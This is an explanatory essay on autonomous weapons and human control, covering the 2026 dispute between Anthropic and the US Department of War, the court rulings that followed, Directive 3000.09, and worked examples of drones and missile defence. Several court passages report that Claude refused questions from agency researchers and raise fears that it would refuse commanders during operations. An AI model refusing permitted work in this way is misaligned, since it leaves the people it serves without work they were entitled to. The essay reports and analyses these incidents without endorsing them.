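### What Anthropic refused and the Pentagon demanded

In 2026 the argument became the subject of a public dispute between the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

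In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an email that the company did not consider Claude safe for either use, based on the model's training and testing. He said the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how these particular models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

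Anthropic's public statement on weapons closely follows the reliability argument. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, quotes the company as not believing that today's frontier models are "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". The company warned that using current models this way would endanger American troops and civilians. "Today's" and "current" imply that a better model could change the company's position. It objected to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that greater accuracy would not remove.

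Even on weapons, Anthropic did not argue from reliability alone. It also maintained that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and in January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance. That phrase suggests limits that the company would not lift just because a system tested well enough. In the exchanges the court quotes, Anthropic did not say what error rate would be low enough.

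The department's case was mainly about authority. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

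The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This promised less than Anthropic was asking for, because an officer who switches on a weapon that then picks its own targets is involved in a sense, even if nobody approves the individual attacks. A limit set by "lawful" use could also allow such weapons, because lawyers disagree about whether the law of war requires a person to judge each attack.

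Amodei refused the day before the deadline, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the requested access. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and made it formal on 3 March. Yet the next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and commented that "we are very close here".

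### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the department on the day of the break. OpenAI says the contract permits all lawful uses, but does not let its models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also described its own layer of safety measures, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that became public in March.

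The clause gives the department what it had asked of Anthropic. It forbids full autonomy only where another rule already requires a human, and the department writes some of those rules. If the department relaxed its policy and no law required a human, the contractual limit would relax too. Anthropic wanted a limit that could change only with its agreement. Other suppliers followed OpenAI into the classified systems. By 1 May, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies there.

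### What the courts decided

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two statutes, and the results conflict. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company under the first statute, which deals with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The department had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it backed away from this once the evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model after delivery. The department also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

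The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the second case. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the ongoing military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the two rulings differed. The majority read the second statute as requiring no hostile motive, only that the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during active operations and that people would die as a result. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malice.

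The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency. Lin had given little weight to refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the appeals court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

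Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the ruling stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

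The department has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow, according to the undisputed facts before Lin.

### Whether the model is reliable, and who may decide

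The dispute mixed the question of whether Claude can select and attack targets without killing the wrong people with the question of whether a supplier may forbid a government to try. Someone can agree with Anthropic about the model and still think that only a government should impose the limit. Hegseth may have been close to this position when he called the company's concerns understandable. Someone can also think the model is good enough and still defend a company's right to sell it on whatever terms it likes.

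Tests would help to show whether Claude was fit to control a weapon, and both sides could have contributed. Anthropic knew how Claude behaved in training, while the department and outside cloud providers ran their own evaluations before approving each version. But the courts did not need to decide whether Claude was fit, and neither ruling does. Anthropic feared that an unsupervised model would attack when it should not. The appeals court was persuaded by the department's nearly opposite concern, that a model would refuse when commanders needed it. A model could have both faults, and fixing one may worsen the other.

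Better test results would not settle who should decide. The case for the government is that voters can remove its leaders, it answers for the conduct of a war, and a commander cannot depend on a company's policy during a battle. Thayer (2026) argues along these lines in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical AI should keep control over lawful military uses. Michael gave an example in the litigation. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to telephone the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which an officer facing an incoming missile would not have time to do.

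The case for the supplier rests on its knowledge of the product. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes are unsafe at high speed should be able to refuse to sell them for racing cars, even if racing is legal. This supports a right to refuse a sale, and a buyer who disagrees can go elsewhere. It gives much less support for a continuing say in individual operations. The two sides were not far apart on that point. Amodei acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies. In court, they mostly fought over how severely a government may penalise a refusal.

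### How engineers expect to let go

In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners who build systems with generative AI in telecommunications, defence, car-making, banking, government and other fields. Nearly all regarded a person in the loop as the current default, and many expected that person to be on the loop later instead. A consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry said that humans "need to always be in the loop at the start", and he expected companies to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grew.

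He also described engineers who did this too early, giving an underwater vehicle more autonomy without repeating its controlled tests. In a test environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its own kill switch. His confidence had been in the version that passed the tests, and the engineers had changed it. Generative models make this problem harder because companies often replace them outright. Lin noted in the order that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. A supervisor who has come to trust one model therefore has only indirect evidence about the next.

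The law, as well as doubts about reliability, held the practitioners back. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that his country's law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, so a person must stay in the loop whatever the technology can do. But he expected that law to change quickly in an active conflict, which could end the requirement even if the machines had not improved. A software architect working on driver assistance, where the target is one failure in 100 million hours, doubted that anyone could yet demonstrate such reliability. "We don't have trustworthiness at all," he said, except for very limited uses.

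The interviews are modest evidence. The researchers chose people for their experience, partly through their own contacts, and did not aim for a representative sample. Many of those interviewed use AI to write software, where a team can often test a change and undo it, so their expectations for their own fields tell us little about when a weapon could operate without human approval. Still, the interviews cast doubt on the claim that a competent person can stop enough errors. Several interviewees said that AI produces work faster than people can review it, and some worried that staff who rely on it lose the skills they need to check it. Companies might then move people on the loop because reviewers cannot keep up, rather than because the AI has proved reliable.

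### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, agrees with Anthropic that generative models are inaccurate, but she argues that armed forces should therefore not use them for targeting at all, even under human supervision. Her objection applies to Anthropic's position as well as the Pentagon's. Anthropic refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning with the company's agreement. According to CNBC, the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The military says that humans made the final decisions there.

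In the benefits example, Khlaaf's position corresponds to the bottom row of the table. When one recommendation in five is wrong, a caseworker who catches 60% of the errors reduces the loss from $300 to $80 per case, but the agency would still do better without the model. The model would be worth using only if the caseworker caught more than 80% of the errors.

Targeting may be harder to supervise than benefits. Suppose a model reads a thousand intercepted messages and reports that a certain house is a command post. An officer who reads only the summary cannot see what the model misread or invented. To check it properly, the officer has to read the messages, which may take nearly as long as doing the analysis by hand and leave no reason to use the model. In the terms used above, c then approaches b, and the share of errors that the officer must catch approaches 100%.

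The reply is that targeting involves many tasks, and some are much easier to check than others. When a model translates a message or picks out the ten minutes of drone footage in which a vehicle appears, an analyst can check the result against the original in moments. Contrary to the assumption in the table, staff working without AI also make mistakes, and tired analysts can miss a family in a courtyard. If their error rate is high, a flawed model under supervision might still save lives.

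Supporters of supervised use would need to show that officers working with a model wrongly attack fewer people than similar officers working without one. Showing that officers catch some errors would not be enough, because the model may introduce more than they catch. The test would have to match the pace and workload of a real campaign, since a reviewer who does well with ten targets a day may do badly with a hundred. Supporters would have to count total deaths as well as the error rate. If a model halves the rate of mistaken strikes but allows commanders to order four times as many strikes, twice as many people die by mistake.

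Khlaaf's side would need to show, for each targeting task the ban would cover, that the errors supervisors miss do more harm than the mistakes staff make without the model. Evidence about summaries of intercepted messages would not justify a ban on translation. A ban based on inaccuracy would also be open to revision, as the demand for supervision is. If a later model and its supervisors made fewer fatal errors than officers working alone, supporters of the ban would need a different reason to keep it.

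## The view that human judgement can be exercised before the attack

Some governments, military lawyers and philosophers think that people can make the important judgements before an attack, instead of checking each action the machine proposes. Engineers decide what a weapon can recognise, testers find out how it behaves, and a commander limits its attacks to certain targets, in a certain place, for a certain time. If they do this well, the argument goes, nobody needs to approve each shot, because people have already decided which shots the weapon may take.

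A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile usually cannot call it back, but most people would still say that the pilot decided to shoot down the aircraft, because the pilot chose the target and knew what the missile would do. Supporters of control in advance apply the same reasoning to weapons that find their own targets, although in that case a person chooses a description of the target rather than a particular aircraft.

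### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US armed forces have worked under a policy of this kind since 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), took effect on 25 January of that year. Its main rule is that designers must make sure a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, including those with nobody on the loop. Reviewers look for human judgement in the "planning and employment processes", so a decision made well before the shot can count. The glossary does not define "appropriate". The United States has told the UN that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context and that a computer might perform some functions better than a person, according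 to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), by the law lecturer Masoud Zamani.

The design rules require a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does. The crew that shot down the American F-18 in 2003 was mistaken about this.

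Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The first review requires approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. By the second review, the weapon's reliability must have been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to deceive it.

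Many systems never reach these officials:

| System | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator has selected | Covered, but no senior review |
| A supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship by firing at incoming missiles | Covered, but no senior review |
| A supervised weapon that defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against equipment such as drones | Covered, but no senior review |
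| A weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Covered, but no senior review |
| A new weapon that searches for vehicles or people and attacks them | Senior review before development and again before fielding |
| An approved autonomous weapon with substantially different algorithms, missions or targets | New senior review at both stages |
| Mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones, and software that is not part of a weapon | Not covered |

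The exemptions for defensive systems resemble the exceptions Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow for guns that shoot at rockets. The omissions in the last row are more contentious. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office that handles the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. Decision-support systems also fall outside the directive unless they are part of a weapon. Software can therefore compile a list of people to bomb without the senior review that a drone searching for the same people would need.

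In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review. The weapon must still allow for appropriate human judgement, but senior officials do not have to check that it does. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

Outsiders know little about how strictly the Pentagon applies its directive. In 2019 Congress's research service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023), and in January 2023 a Pentagon official would not say whether any had. The 2023 edition of the directive is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart and a working group to support the reviews. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought it made the procedure usable without adding any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive also calls for designers to reduce the risk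 of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable.

American policy began to change again in 2026. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing practice, which Directive 3000.09 does not make compulsory. A Spanish version of the story, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update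 its policy on autonomy in weapons. A revision was therefore due by early September and may alter the 2023 rules. In July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Turkey's statement

Other governments think a person can exercise control in advance. Turkey accepted the Geneva text in September 2026 on the understanding that it does not require constant, direct human control. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate added that a paragraph on the human role did not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The delegate gave self-protection and navigation as examples.

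The Chair promised to record the statement, and no other delegation asked to reply before he suspended the meeting. The statement remains one country's interpretation, because the other delegations' silence at the end of a long day does not mean they agreed. But the interpretation is plausible, since the text does not require a person to approve each attack. Turkey went further and denied that the words create any legal standard beyond the existing law of war.

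### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical support for this view comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who published an account of meaningful human control in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control what they do if their conduct responds to reasons and comes from a way of deciding that they have made their own. It doesn't matter whether they could have done otherwise at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea to whole systems made up of machines, the people who use them and the organisations around them. They set two conditions:

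- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

Suppose an air-defence battery in automatic mode holds its fire whenever an aircraft sends a friendly identification signal. While the signal works, the battery tracks its commander's strong reason to spare friendly aircraft. If a friendly aircraft's transmitter fails, the commander still has that reason, but the battery no longer tracks it. He may still meet the tracing condition if he knew about this weakness when he switched the battery on.

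Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and approval alone isn't enough to satisfy them. Article 36 imagines an operator who presses the fire button whenever a light comes on. That operator is in the loop, but the weapon would fire at a school bus if the light came on for one, so it does not track anyone's reasons for sparing children.

The account depends heavily on which reasons count as "relevant". A weapon could respond perfectly to the reasons of a brutal commander, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not want to call that a moral success. Someone has to decide whose reasons count, and the law of war gives only part of the answer. Tracking is also a matter of degree. No weapon responds to every fact that might matter, and the account sets no limit on how many a weapon may miss.

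Zamani thinks any standard of this kind works better as a framework for writing rules and reviewing weapons than as a test on the battlefield. He notes that some munitions cannot return once activated, but considers accountability for them relatively easy to establish because a person decided to activate them. This argument addresses tracing but not tracking, because a munition can fail to respond when the facts change even if someone is clearly responsible for it.

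### Weapons that extend a commander's will

A related argument holds that a weapon with nobody on the loop can extend its commander's will, as any tool does. Suppose a commander wants her base to shoot down every rocket aimed at it. She would approve every shot if asked, so a machine that fires without asking gives her the same result sooner. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Brian Cox, a legal writer who takes this view of the C-RAM gun in automatic mode. The gun applies the judgement of engineers who studied incoming projectiles and wrote rules for recognising them, so in his opinion humans "truly make the targeting decision".

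The argument works only if the commander would say yes every time. She nearly always would for rockets falling on a base. But if she ordered a machine to attack armed men in a town, she would want to spare some of those who fit the description, such as police officers or fighters trying to surrender, and the machine would attack them anyway. So a weapon carries out a commander's will only as far as its description of the target includes everything that would change her answer.

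### DiNapoli's case against the loop

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop vocabulary. He argues that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The air force's planned uncrewed "wingman" aircraft poses the same problem, because a pilot who tells it what to do may or may not be in its loop. DiNapoli adds that the vocabulary sets no standard for what the person must contribute, so someone asleep at the controls still counts as being in the loop. He also thinks it treats the machine as central and fits people around it.

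His strongest example concerns work done before a system is used. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. An investigator who looks only at a system's operators can miss the role of its designers.

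DiNapoli keeps the phrase "meaningful human control", however, and defines it more loosely than Article 36 does. He considers control generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, operating it or supervising it, and the less they do in one of these roles, the more they must do in the others. He compares this to a father walking with two four-year-olds towards a busy road. The father trusts his own child to stop when told because he has taught her for years, but he may have to take the neighbour's child by the hand.

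He also rejects the requirement, found in three of the four definitions he compares, that a person be able to intervene during an attack. He argues that states already use weapons that would fail it. That shows states would have to change or give up those weapons to meet the requirement, but it doesn't show that the requirement is wrong. The ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control once a weapon is choosing targets.

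However, dropping the loop terms would make it easier for a government to claim meaningful control without saying whether anyone can stop the weapon, which families living near the target would want to know.

### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" as well. They argue that the term implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. In Australian military doctrine, control concerns carrying out orders, while command is broader and includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues expect people to move from controlling robots to commanding them as the robots become more capable.

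Their model is *mission command*, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risk she accepts, and leaves her subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Armies do this because a captain on the spot often knows more than headquarters, and because radio links fail. If a captain has orders to take a bridge so that supplies can cross, and finds it destroyed, he will look for another crossing without waiting for permission.

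He can do so because he understands what the bridge was for. Mission command relies on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves give a mixed verdict on whether machines can meet several of its principles. Captains are also accountable for their actions, and a commander can judge them from years of training together. A weapon given only a list of permitted targets has an instruction without the purpose behind it, even if giving it the list is called command. A more advanced system might infer the purpose, but the commander would have to know how it interprets her orders.

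### A loitering munition with three limits

Suppose a commander needs to destroy an enemy air-defence radar before her aircraft fly past. She has a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It carries one warhead. She limits it to radar emitters whose signals match the enemy's air-defence radar, inside a square 5 km on each side, for 30 minutes. If it finds nothing, it disarms itself and crashes. Nobody approves the dive, and nobody can call the munition back.

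Directive 3000.09 would class the munition as an autonomous weapon because the commander has chosen a kind of target, and the directive does not treat a model of tank or aircraft as a "specific target group" selected by an operator. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair in Geneva took the same approach, counting a system as autonomous if it selects which objects within a class to attack. If the commander's staff had located a particular radar and sent the munition to home in on it, the munition would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review.

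She can still know a lot about what she is authorising. Her staff can mark every school, clinic and village in the square and estimate who might be near a radar at each place. The munition will not weigh civilian harm against military advantage when it dives, so her judgement has to hold for the worst place in the square where a radar could be. If a strike in one village would cause excessive civilian harm, she has to exclude that village.

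Some invented figures show what happens as she loosens the limits. Call an object "wrong" if it fits the munition's description but she would not want to attack it, such as a matching radar parked beside a clinic. Let A be the area in square kilometres and t the search time in hours. Let u be the number of wrong objects per square kilometre that her staff missed before launch, and v the number that appear per square kilometre per hour afterwards. The expected number of wrong objects is

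N = A(u + vt).

If u = 0.0004 and v = 0.0008, her original order gives N = 25 × (0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.02, or about one wrong object in every 50 missions. Suppose also that searching for any radar, including airport and weather radars, makes wrong objects 20 times as common.

| Order | Expected wrong objects per mission |
|---|---|
| Air-defence radars, 5 km square, 30 minutes | 0.02 |
| The same, but for 6 hours | 0.13 |
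| The same as the original, but any radar | 0.4 |
| The same as the original, but a 50 km square | 2 |

A wrong object in the square does not necessarily lead to a wrongful strike, because the munition may find the right radar first. The figures also understate the risk in the largest square. Staff who can study 25 square kilometres carefully will miss more in 2,500, so u would rise with the area.

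Each change takes away a different part of what she knows. With six hours, she still knows where the villages are, but not who will be near a radar when the munition dives. With the larger square, she no longer knows the places and can judge only whether attacks on radars are acceptable in general. If the munition may attack any radar, her order no longer matches her purpose, since destroying a weather station does not help her aircraft. Adding warheads would cause another problem, because a first strike brings rescuers to the scene before the second.

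No exact distance or time marks the point at which she stops knowing. A reasonable test is whether she would give the same answer for everything the munition might attack. Her original order nearly passes. Each of the others falls further short than the last, although a six-hour search over empty sea might pass easily. She could also regain some freedom with a radio link that lets her abort the dive, but links fail. Zamani notes that the remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot often malfunctioned in Syria.

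Amoroso and Tamburrini object to control exercised mainly in planning because conditions may change after launch. Their objection applies even to the original order. Ten minutes into the search, the enemy might move the radar into a clinic's courtyard, or the radar's crew might try to surrender. The commander understood the weapon and signed the order, so the tracing condition holds. But she now has a decisive reason not to attack, and the munition cannot respond to it. A short time limit reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the example, changes after launch account for half the expected wrong objects in a 30-minute search and 92% of them in a six-hour search.

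Supporters can reply that commanders accept a similar risk when they fire a cruise missile, which may fly for an hour before it strikes. But someone has normally chosen and examined the place a cruise missile will hit, whereas the loitering munition selects both where and when to strike.

DiNapoli gives an example that counts against his own view. An autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a city, waits until they reach a quieter street and fires, killing several civilians. The strike is arguably lawful. One block further on, the fighters would have been in a clearing with no civilians, and a human operator might have waited. Someone could have programmed the drone to wait for the clearing, but only if they had foreseen that situation.

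Situations are harder to anticipate with systems that learn. Engineers can write down the frequencies and pulse patterns that make a radar seeker attack. A neural network that recognises military vehicles in video has no such list, so testers must infer from samples what it will attack. If it makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000, but only in conditions like those of the trials. DiNapoli argues that testing can provide enough understanding without a view of the inner workings, as Kepler described the motion of the planets before Newton explained it. The comparison leaves out deception by an enemy, who has strong reason to make a clinic's van look like a missile launcher, or the reverse.

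The directive requires further testing when engineers change a system after its initial operational tests. That works for occasional updates, but a weapon that kept learning in the field would keep moving away from the version that testers examined. A generative model that plans the attack itself raises a further difficulty. If it were told to suppress air defences in a district, it might choose to hit a power station that supplies the radars, even though no one had listed the station as a target or checked which hospitals it also supplies. Simple separate software could still keep the weapon inside its square and switch it off after 30 minutes. That would limit where and when it attacks, but the commander also has to know what it will choose to attack.

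## The view that weapons must sometimes act without waiting for a person

Some soldiers, ministers and weapons makers argue that a rule requiring a person to approve each attack can get people killed. They want a weapon to be able to act without approval when an attack arrives faster than anyone can respond, when the enemy has jammed the radio link, when there are too few operators, or when the enemy's own weapons act without approval. Few of them want machines to make every decision.

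### Fourteen seconds

Suppose a missile flies at 700 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound, and a base's radar detects it 10 km away. It will arrive in

10,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 14 seconds.

If an officer takes ten seconds to approve a shot, about four seconds remain and the missile is only 3 km away.

The delay also deprives the base of its second and third chances to intercept the missile. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an interceptor flies as fast as the missile, so the two meet halfway between the base and the missile's position when the interceptor was launched. The battery fires again after each miss without new approval. It cannot intercept anything within 1 km, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting.

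| Delay before the first launch | Interceptors the battery can try | Chance that the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3% |
| 5 seconds | 2 | 9% |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 30% |
| 12 seconds | 0 | 100% |

If an officer takes ten seconds to think, the missile becomes about ten times as likely to hit the base. Nobody is aboard the missile, and its speed and course leave little doubt about what it will do. Waiting is therefore very dangerous and usually protects nobody, which is why even Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want human control to be permanent, accept a human veto in this case instead of requiring human approval.

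The calculation supports putting the crew on the loop, but it doesn't justify removing them. They can hardly veto a first shot that is fired immediately, but they decide when to turn on the automatic mode, may know which friendly aircraft are due, and can stop the battery after a mistake. Patriot units have still shot down friendly aircraft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that short decision times and automation bias turn supervision on the loop into rubber-stamping. If that is right, such a battery is safe mainly when few other aircraft are nearby.

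Ukraine applies similar reasoning to attack drones, which are much slower than missiles but arrive in large numbers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes the country's Octopus interceptor, which is designed to destroy Russian drones in flight without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules commanders have set in advance. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that another system automates 95% of the work of intercepting a Shahed, a long-range attack drone. That figure alone does not show whether a person approves the final attack, because approval is only a small part of the work.

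### Why a street is different

Suppose a drone is flying over a town, 2 km from a man who may be carrying a rifle. At 20 metres per second, it needs 100 seconds to reach him. An operator can think for sixty seconds without delaying the attack. The drone can circle if the operator needs longer.

It is also much harder to judge the man's intentions from his movements than the missile's target from its course. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, but wants people to keep the decision to kill in close combat on the ground.

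The argument from speed is strong when a gunman in a town is already shooting at soldiers, because a weapon that automatically returned fire might save some of them. But the weapon would fire at the place the shots seemed to come from, and there may be a family in the next room. Firing at once at the incoming missile was acceptable because there was little to weigh against the danger to the base.

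Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues for machine speed first in computer networks, where mistakes are less likely to kill. It cites a tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack exploiting it fell below one day in 2026. If a person has to review every repair, attackers may exploit the flaw before it is fixed. The author thinks physical combat creates the same pressure but does not want armies to rush into full autonomy there, and calls for rules that separate reversible actions, such as a software repair that a company can undo, from irreversible ones.

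### Jammed links

A drone pilot usually steers the drone and receives its camera feed over a radio link. Both armies in Ukraine jam these links. If a drone may attack only with a person's approval, the enemy can stop it from attacking by cutting the link, and people who favour autonomy want to prevent this.

A drone that loses its link to the pilot could abandon the attack, continue towards the target the pilot chose, or look for a target of its own. Most of the autonomy in Ukraine's attack drones has been for continuing towards the pilot's target. In *terminal guidance*, the pilot chooses a target, such as a vehicle, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. According to a CSIS study summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), this raises the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. One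 or two drones can then do what used to take eight or nine, and one company's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

These gains are large, and a person still chooses the target, usually with little time for the scene to change between the link failing and the strike. Jamming is therefore a good reason to let software finish an attack that a person has begun, but a much weaker reason to let it choose whom to attack, especially as both armies also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

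Jamming can also send autonomous drones astray. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, which mentions Russian electronic interference as one possible explanation. Some designers try to do without satellite signals. Russia's V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, which Ukrainian intelligence thinks is a response to Ukraine's jamming of satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

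### Too few operators

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", and his eventual goal is full autonomy for drones. According to The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. The same article puts Ukrainian frontline units at 50–60% of authorised strength and cites Fedorov as saying that 200,000 troops are absent without leave.

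His nearer goal, however, is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would get them out of danger while keeping them in the loop. Ukraine has done this with armed ground robots, which held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025 while their operators worked from safe places.

Approving an attack also takes much less labour than flying a drone to it. If a flight takes 20 minutes and a decision takes ten seconds, one person could in theory approve attacks by 120 drones in the time it takes to fly one. In practice the number would be far lower, partly because people who approve attacks all day may stop looking closely. Still, an army that is short of pilots can automate the flying and have a person approve each attack, provided the link to the drone holds. The shortage is an argument for removing the person only when the army also expects jamming or an enemy attack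 too large for its staff to handle.

### What reportedly happened in Ukraine

CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. Two later reports describe drones, first Ukrainian and then Russian, that chose their own targets.

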